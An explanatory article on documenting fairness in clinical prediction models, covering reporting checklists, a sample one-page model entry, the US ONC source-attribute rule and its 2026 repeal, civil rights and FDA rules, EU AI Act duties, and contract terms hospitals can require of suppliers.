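If a supplier tests a model in every patient group and finds a large gap in missed cases, a hospital can act on that result only if someone documents it and shares it with the hospital. Researchers have agreed in some detail on what this documentation should contain. The United States has required part of it for electronic health record software since January 2025, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

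### What good documentation contains

TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for anyone who publishes a study of a clinical prediction model. It spreads its questions about fairness through the whole paper:

| Part of the paper | What to report |
|---|---|
| Background | Known health inequalities between social groups |
| Data preparation | Whether cleaning and quality checks were similar in every group |
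| Outcome | Why the researchers chose it, and whether staff assessed it in the same way in every group |
| Assessors | The qualifications and demographic characteristics of anyone whose judgement supplied the outcome or an input |
| Methods | Any steps taken to make the model fair, and the reasons for them |
| Results | Performance in the main groups, with confidence intervals |
| Discussion | What the results mean for fairness |

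The outcome item matters most for proxy labels. The developer of the care-management algorithm would have had to explain in writing why the algorithm predicted cost.

A paper can follow the whole TRIPOD+AI checklist and still describe a bad model, so readers also need a way to judge the study. PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it. Both sets cover the patients and data sources, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. If a paper reports that doctors tested for the disease more often in one group than in another, it satisfies TRIPOD+AI, but a reviewer using PROBAST+AI should count the unequal testing against the study. The reviewer also rates applicability, meaning how well the study's patients, inputs and outcome match the reader's own question. A hospital can use this part to decide whether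 a supplier's evidence applies to its own wards.

STANDING Together (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) makes 29 recommendations about data, with contributions from more than 350 people in 58 countries. Some are for people who compile datasets, who should describe who is in the data, who is missing and why, and how they assigned patients to groups. In the Californian cancer study, for example, the health system had inferred some patients' ethnicity from their preferred language, and readers need to know that to interpret the results by group. The other recommendations are for developers who use a dataset, who should work out in advance which groups the model might harm and test it in those groups.

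All three are voluntary. A journal can insist on them, but most hospitals buy their models from companies that may never submit a paper.

### A one-page entry for the two-group model

Most of this fits on a page. Suppose that the invented model predicts readmission, and that the hospital arranges a nurse's call and an early appointment for every patient it flags. The entry might look like this, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

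| Item | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested, none used in training | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readmitted | 200 | 110 |
| Sensitivity | 175 of 200, 87.5% (82% to 91%) | 70 of 110, 63.6% (54% to 72%) |
| False positive rate | 325 of 800, 40.6% (37% to 44%) | 130 of 890, 14.6% (12% to 17%) |
| Positive predictive value | 175 of 500, 35% (31% to 39%) | 70 of 200, 35% (29% to 42%) |
| Observed risk where the model predicts 35% and 5% | 35% and 5% | 35% and 5% |
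| Net benefit (flagging everyone instead) | 0.094 (0) | 0.038 (−0.113) |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome that matters | Becoming ill enough to need hospital again within 30 days |
| Label | Unplanned readmission to this hospital within 30 days |
| Known fault in the label | It omits patients who went to another hospital or could not get to one. Nobody has checked whether this is more common in B |
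| Inputs | Age, sex, diagnoses, earlier admissions and blood results. Group membership is not an input |
| Threshold | 20%, because staff judged one useful call to be worth four unneeded ones |
| Likely cause of the gap in sensitivity | More of B's cases have a low predicted risk. A missing input or missing readmissions could also explain it |
| Not tested | Combinations of group, sex and age, which had too few cases |
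| Next steps | Telephone 100 randomly chosen low-risk patients in B to ask about other hospitals. Count alerts by group every month and repeat the full test every year |

The counts are worth including because a safety committee can use them to calculate any measure the supplier left out. The rows about the label and the cause of the gap are the hardest to fill in honestly, because the supplier has to commit to an explanation that later evidence may contradict.

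### The American disclosure rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and more than 96% of them have it. Certification therefore let ONC regulate models that no other agency examined. ONC's HTI-1 rule, completed in December 2023, added a criterion on decision support that applied from 1 January 2025 (ONC, 2023).

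Under that criterion, a developer whose certified software included a predictive tool had to supply 31 *source attributes*, in nine categories. They covered the tool's purpose, its developer and funder, the situations in which nobody should use it, its training data, its performance and its upkeep. Eleven of them concerned fairness or the make-up of the data:

| Category | Attributes that concern fairness |
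|---|---|
| Development | Whether the inputs include race, ethnicity, language, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, date of birth, social circumstances or health assessments; how well the training data represented patients on these characteristics |
| Fairness process | How the developer tried to make the output fair; how it tried to reduce bias |
| External validation | Where else anyone had tested validity and fairness; how representative those patients were |
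| Performance | Fairness in test data from the original source; fairness in data from elsewhere |
| Maintenance | How, and how often, the developer monitors fairness; fairness in local data |
| Updates | How often the developer corrects problems with validity or fairness |

Developers also had to carry out risk management, which meant finding and reducing possible harms related to fairness, safety, privacy and other matters.

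The criterion had three weaknesses. First, ONC did not prescribe a measure of fairness, so a supplier could report similar AUROCs in every group without reporting how many cases the tool missed in each. Second, the software could show information as unavailable if it concerned external validation, performance outside the original data or the schedule for updates. That exception covered five of the 11 attributes in the table, including the one a buyer most needs, fairness at other hospitals. Third, developers had to fill in the card only for tools they supplied themselves. For a model from another company, or one the hospital had built, the software only had to provide a place to record the information.

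Access was limited too. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that end users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link. In practice, each customer chose a limited set of staff who could open the cards. Patients, outside researchers and hospitals still choosing a record system had no right to see them. Developers had to publish only a summary of their risk management.

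### Why the agency withdrew the requirement

ONC proposed removing the cards on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the requirement began. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives the effective date as 28 December. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, including decision support, which remains without its main contents. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the requirements to display source attributes and keep them up to date, as well as the risk management requirements, including federal audits of how developers watch for declining performance.

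ONC's main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the cards. In a letter opposing the change, the California Department of Justice (2026) quotes ONC's proposal, in which the agency said it had found no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or edited one attribute. ONC also found no published research showing that the cards had helped hospitals evaluate or use AI. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on ASTP/ONC Health Care Technology Interoperability Proposed Rule* (2026), the agency also looked for cases in which a card had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data, and found none.

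The complaint about this costly rule is fair, but little evidence supports it. The cards had existed for 12 months, and nobody was required to count who read them. A committee that rejected a tool after reading its card would have had little reason to publish that decision.

Cost was the second reason. The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $108.1 million a year, worth $1.55 billion today if the savings continue indefinitely. Those figures cover every change in the rule, so they do not show what the cards cost. The full rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also predicts that lower barriers will bring more competitors into the market and give hospitals more choice. Developers of certified software had complained that technology companies outside the programme could sell similar tools without any cards. They were right, and ONC could not have extended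 the requirement to companies that never sought certification.

Finally, ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the repeal, points out that many tools in the electronic health record are not subject to FDA review, so the discrimination rule is their only federal check.

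### The case for keeping the cards

A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed this part of it, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), by the founder of the company Precoh, says that procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees use the cards to compare suppliers and to check later whether a tool performs as promised. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, heard from members that the criterion was one of their few sources of standard information about AI when they chose and installed tools.

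If these were the real readers, data on how often clinicians clicked would not include them. One committee member might open a card once, before the tool went live, and affect the care of every patient afterwards. But the association gave no figures either, and did not describe a purchase that a card had changed.

California's letter has the most evidence. In August 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals had relied on suppliers' assurances that their tools were unbiased, and they generally could not see how the tools worked because suppliers treated the details as trade secrets. Some had removed race from the data, but they reported no checks on whether this reduced bias. The letter also cites the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90%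 of the more than 150 members who answered its 2025 survey rated transparency as important, and 36 health systems have tried its model card.

These findings show that hospitals lacked information and wanted it. They are weaker evidence that the federal cards supplied it, because the inquiry began more than two years before the requirement did, and people who join a coalition on responsible AI are likely to favour transparency. The attorney general partly concedes this by suggesting that ONC should improve cards that hospitals find hard to use. The essay in The Regulatory Review proposes machine-readable cards with a record of every version, so that hospitals could check them continuously.

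ONC did accept a similar argument elsewhere in the same rule. It had proposed dropping all 13 privacy and security criteria, but then kept them. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that favours the rule, reports that providers had feared having to verify those features themselves, and that small and rural ones doubted they could get them written into a contract. Gayed thinks it was sensible to treat security, which buyers cannot easily check, differently from the way a supplier explains its AI. But buyers cannot easily check a model's training data either, although a hospital can at least measure error rates on its own patients if it has enough of them.

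### What civil rights law asks of hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes almost every American hospital. A regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any method that supports a clinical decision, from a neural network to a paper flowchart. The duty falls on the hospital, whoever built the tool, and since May 2025 it has had two steps:

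1. Make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
2. For each tool identified, make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that its use will lead to discrimination.

What counts as reasonable depends on the hospital. When the health department issued the regulation in 2024, it said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, whether staff used the tool as its developer intended, what the developer had told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital had a process for evaluating tools. One of the source attributes listed the sensitive inputs, which gave hospitals the information they needed for the first step. California argues in its letter that compliance will be much harder without the source attributes. Hospitals can still ask suppliers for this information, but suppliers no longer have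 to reply.

The first step is a poor guide to which tools are unfair. Nearly every clinical model uses age, and most use sex, so a hospital that follows the regulation literally will list almost everything it runs. The readmission model in the sample entry would be listed because it uses age and sex, although the gap that matters is between A and B. The care-management algorithm would have been listed for the same reason, but the listing would not have directed anyone to the label, which caused the racial bias. A version that used only diagnoses and past costs could have been left off the list, and so also missed by the second step, which applies only to tools identified in the first.

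The general ban on discrimination applies to such a tool whatever its inputs are, but the hospital would have no specific duty to look for the problem. A better inventory would record each tool's label as well as its inputs, and whether anyone has compared the label with a more direct measure of need.

The department's explanation also excludes administrative tools, such as those for patient scheduling, from the two steps, although the general ban still covers them. California's letter describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted missed appointments and led the clinic to double-book poor and marginalised patients more often than others. State law may go further. In early 2025 the attorney general advised that double-booking patients on the basis of such predictions could be illegal in California. Using past insurance claims to decide who gets care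 could also be illegal, if people who had little access before then lose out again. This second example closely resembles the use of the proxy label in the care-management algorithm.

The federal duty remained in place in 2026, and ONC relied on it when it dropped the cards, but it is unclear how firmly the government will enforce it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases of *disparate impact*, in which a practice harms one group more than another without any intent to discriminate. Almost all the biased models researchers have found do this kind of harm. The order did not change the text of the regulation, which a later administration could enforce more strictly, so a hospital that skips the two steps now takes a risk.

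### What the FDA leaves outside device review

Much of the software that hospitals use to predict risk is not legally a medical device. Under an American law of 2016, software escapes the FDA's device rules if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as the contents of a patient's record.
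- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on how it interprets these conditions. It now chooses not to enforce device rules against some tools that offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. A sepsis alarm is still likely to count as a device, because staff who have to act at once cannot check the reasoning behind it. A tool that helps a doctor plan a patient's discharge is more likely to avoid review.

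The fourth condition gives suppliers some reason to keep documenting their models. A clinician can hardly check the basis of a recommendation without knowing what data it rests on, and the guidance advises developers to describe the data, the method and the validation results in plain language. But a supplier that decides its own tool is not a device does not have to send this description to the FDA.

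FDA review would not necessarily produce the missing evidence on fairness. The Regulatory Review's essay reports that the agency had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, and that randomised trials supported fewer than 2% of them. It also cites a 2025 analysis which found that most public summaries for devices cleared by the most common route lacked details of the study design, sample size and patient demographics. Models that hospitals build for themselves and assistants based on language models often fall outside the agency's oversight. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI asks for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*) but imposes no duties.

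### The European rules

European Union device law, by contrast, covers most software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and usually requires an independent body to assess it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI that needs such an assessment as *high-risk*. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are also high-risk, whether or not they are devices.

The developer of a high-risk system must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. It must check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, and take steps to prevent them. If it cannot detect a bias any other way, it may process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards. Where hospitals seldom record ethnicity, nobody could otherwise compare ethnic groups. The developer must also give the hospital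 instructions that include, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of patients.

These duties resemble the fairness parts of the American cards, but they also require European developers to look for bias and act on what they find. An American developer could satisfy the certification rule by describing what it had done about bias, even if that was very little. Like ONC, the EU does not specify which measure of fairness to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

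The duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for free-standing systems such as emergency triage, and a year later for AI in medical devices. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission has separately proposed changes to its device law that would take medical devices out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules. A European hospital that buys a risk score today can therefore rely on device law, but not on the AI Act's bias provisions.

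### What a hospital can require by contract

Where no regulator requires the information, a hospital has to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every update. A guide to AI governance, *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, already requires the attributes whenever a tool enters the institution. It also requires them for models that a hospital builds itself, on the grounds that the hospital is then acting as a developer. ONC's rule applied only to developers of certified software, but extending it to in-house models is sensible, since they can be as biased as purchased ones.

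The attributes alone would leave the same gaps as the American rule. The table adds terms for problems auditors have met in practice.

| Term | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact label and the full list of inputs | Finding proxy labels, and meeting the first step of 92.210 |
| Results for each group, with the number of patients and cases | Calculating other measures, and pooling results with other hospitals |
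| A period of silent running before the hospital commits itself | Testing the model on local patients |
| Every score, with its time and a patient identifier that matches the hospital's records | Auditing by group without losing patients when linking the data |
| The right to change the threshold, recalibrate the model or switch it off | Acting on what an audit finds |
| Notice before each update, with the old version available for comparison | Finding out whether an update has made one group's predictions worse |
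| Freedom to share audit results, and a duty on the supplier to tell all its customers about serious faults | Helping hospitals that cannot run their own audits |

The fourth term looks trivial, but Stanford's auditors lost many of their clinicians' answers for want of such a link.

Suppliers will resist some of these disclosures. A full list of inputs may reveal a trade secret, though a hospital can usually deal with that by promising confidentiality. Naming the label reveals much less, and a supplier that refuses to name it is asking its customers to act on a number without knowing what it means.

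Large academic hospitals may get most of these terms, but small ones have less bargaining power. The model often comes from the record system's supplier, and a rural hospital is not going to replace the whole system because of a clause about one risk score. The American Hospital Association warned, in discussing other criteria, that suppliers often charge extra for features that certification no longer requires. Suppliers could charge extra for documentation too. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports, without giving a source, that Epic has promised to keep providing documentation. Smaller developers have made no such general commitment, and Epic could withdraw its promise.

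A small hospital may lack the money and staff for an audit like Stanford's. It also has too few patients to test a model in every group, so it relies more than a large hospital does on evidence from elsewhere, but has less power to demand it.

Sharing the work would help. Purchasing groups could negotiate one set of terms for all their member hospitals. Hospitals that use the same model could agree on a common template, such as the coalition's card, and publish their counts for each patient group. The government could pay for some of the testing. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that the health sector has told the health department it wants help evaluating AI tools.

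A small hospital that can get none of these things still decides for itself whether to switch a tool on. Leaving it off may deprive patients of some benefit. But if the supplier will not disclose what the model predicts or how often it misses cases in each group, the hospital cannot estimate that benefit or know which patients would go without it.
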